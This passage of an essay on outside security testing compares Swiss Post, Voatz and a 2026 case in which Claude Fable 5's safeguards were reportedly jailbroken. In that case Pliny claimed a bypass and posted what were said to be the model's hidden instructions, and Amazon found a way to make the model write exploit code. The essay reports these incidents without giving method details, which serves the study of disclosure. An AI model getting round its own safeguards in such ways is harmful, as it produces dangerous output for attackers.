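The agreement with the clients also mattered. Sheila Nix of Tusk told StateScoop that with something so complex and new "you need to err on the side of transparency". A foundation that wants officials to adopt a technology has a reason to publish a favorable audit, but the clients allowed publication of this one even though its findings were unfavorable.

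The MIT study may explain why the clients published the audit. Newspapers had already covered the flaws, so hiding the audit would have looked terrible and kept little secret. That would fit the premise that unaffiliated testers create outside pressure. But the clients ordered the audit two months before the study came out and may always have meant to publish it. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing the December contract's terms on publication.

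### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to selected partners because it is so good at hacking. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. In its launch post, Anthropic said that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. It also disclosed that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests.

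Anthropic published these results itself. Its *System Card* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusions about the model's hacking skills at length, including the number of simulated attacks the model completed. But the launch post gives no count of any narrower jailbreaks found in the bounty, and "no universal jailbreak" would be true whether testers found none of these or dozens.

**The public claim.** Shortly after Fable 5 launched, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had got past its restrictions. They posted screenshots and what they said were Anthropic's hidden instructions to the model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information anyone could find. It also said that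 a wider search of recent use had found no sign that anyone had beaten the safeguards to get something truly dangerous.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes the model's own refusals, which it admits people can talk the model out of, from separate filters meant to stop the worst material. Someone who gets past a refusal but not the filters has beaten a safeguard in the ordinary sense. They may not have found anything dangerous, though, and screenshots are poor evidence of whether they have. It should be easier to settle which model gave the answers, because Anthropic says it notifies users when Opus 4.8 takes over. Full records of the sessions might have shown those notices, but only Anthropic could search other users' conversations.

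Researchers at Amazon were also testing Fable 5 that week. They found a way to make it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, and he did that day.

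Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon called officials that night to share its report and that at least five other companies called the administration. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. The accounts are compatible, but they rely heavily on unnamed sources. Amazon said only that governments often ask it for advice about security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

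Fable 5 had been public for three days by Friday. That afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at the company. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. It couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

The two sides gave different accounts of how this happened. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes a post by David Sacks, a White House adviser, who wrote that a "trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak. According to Sacks, the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he had refused. Anthropic said that the government had given it no specific details of the national security concern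 and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who now runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained and that the researchers had used the model as ordinary defenders would. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her, but she has criticised confidential bounties for years and isn't an obvious ally of companies that run them.

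Later tests supported Anthropic's view of the finding. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, some of them much weaker, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so someone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests for help with code more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

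Anthropic then opened its cyber jailbreak programme, which reportedly requires no NDA. It promised to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and said it would tell the government about significant jailbreaks. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on the severity scale for jailbreaks. If the company's tests of other models are right, the finding that led to Fable 5 going offline might rate no higher than "informational" on Anthropic's draft scale, because it gave attackers nothing new.

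This case only partly fits the premise about ties. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of its partners for Mythos, reported the flaw to the company first. But it then told the government, within three days of the launch, which did Anthropic far more damage than a post on social media would have. In the usual funding tie, the developer pays the tester. Here the tester had invested in the developer, so Amazon risked the value of its own investment.

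Amazon's standing with both sides seems to have made officials take the report seriously, since Sacks stressed the partner's credibility. Pliny's claim was public from the start and led to nothing comparable that anyone has reported. But the two findings were different, so comparing them can't show how much the source mattered.

Amazon's report may not have been the main reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, write that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also quarrelled with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models and who should have access to Mythos.

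It isn't clear what confidentiality terms, if any, Amazon had agreed to, so the case is weak evidence about contracts. But it does show that a finding can become public without its finder publishing it. Amazon reported privately to Anthropic and then to officials. The public found out because a product with so many users suddenly disappeared, which nobody could hide and Anthropic had to explain. Once the government had acted on the report, Anthropic also had a strong reason to describe the finding publicly, because it thought the details supported its position.

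### The cases side by side

| | Swiss Post, 2019 | Voatz, 2020 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited testers | Certifiers and more than 3,000 people in a public test | Homeland Security, bounty hunters and Trail of Bits | Two governments, private organisations and bounty hunters |
| What they found | 16 minor problems in the public test | Trail of Bits confirmed MIT's findings and added more | No universal jailbreak, though the UK institute made progress towards one |
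| Others who reported flaws | Lewis, Pereira and Teague | Researchers at MIT | Pliny the Liberator, and Amazon, an investor |
| What they found | Critical flaws in the checks on the vote | Ways to alter, stop or expose votes | A disputed jailbreak, and a narrow one |
| Who published | The researchers, Swiss Post and the Chancellery | MIT, then Trail of Bits | Pliny, Anthropic and journalists |
| How soon | First flaw 33 days after the code came out | Audit 21 days after its delivery to the clients | Both findings within days of launch |
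| What followed | No use of the system in the May vote, then published reviews | HackerOne dropped Voatz | A 19-day suspension and a new reporting programme |

In all three cases the developer disputed how much a finding mattered, and outsiders could assess the dispute only because some of the evidence was public. Voatz said the MIT researchers had tested an old app, but the audit undermined that defence. Anthropic said Amazon's finding was trivial, and the published comparison with other models supported that argument, so publication can also favour the developer.

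### Why cases like these can't give a rate

We know about these three systems because somebody published findings about them. If MIT's researchers had told only Voatz, and Voatz had kept its audit private, we could not discuss the case here. A collection of case histories therefore includes almost no cases in which the findings stayed secret, however common such cases are.

The public record may show little of what contracted testers find. In an invented example, contracted testers in each of two industries find some serious flaws, and their clients keep all of them secret. A flaw becomes public only if an outsider also finds it and publishes it.

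| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws that contracted testers find | 20 | 200 |
| Flaws that outsiders also find and publish | 10 | 10 |
| Share that becomes public | 50% | 5% |

If one industry hid half of its flaws and another hid 95%, a researcher could still find ten case histories in each, all about an outsider who exposed a flaw. Even a careful reading wouldn't reveal the difference between the industries, because the cases contain no information about the flaws that stayed hidden.

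When a company commissions an audit, fixes the problems and posts the report on its website, few journalists write about it. The cases people remember involve a rejected finding, a legal threat or a government order. Case histories may therefore leave out many findings that developers published without dispute, as well as those they suppressed, and it's hard to say which gap is larger.

A single case is still enough to disprove a sweeping claim. The Voatz audit shows that a paid auditor's damaging report can become public, and the Swiss public test shows that a large crowd can miss the worst flaw. But neither case shows how often such things happen.

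To estimate that, researchers would have to choose their cases without regard to what became public. For example, they could list every AI model released in a given year and ask each developer and its testers how many findings they had and what happened to them. Some would refuse to answer, but researchers could count the refusals. Swiss Post comes closer to this than most organisations because it published the results of its public test in 2019 and again in 2025, when there was almost nothing to report.
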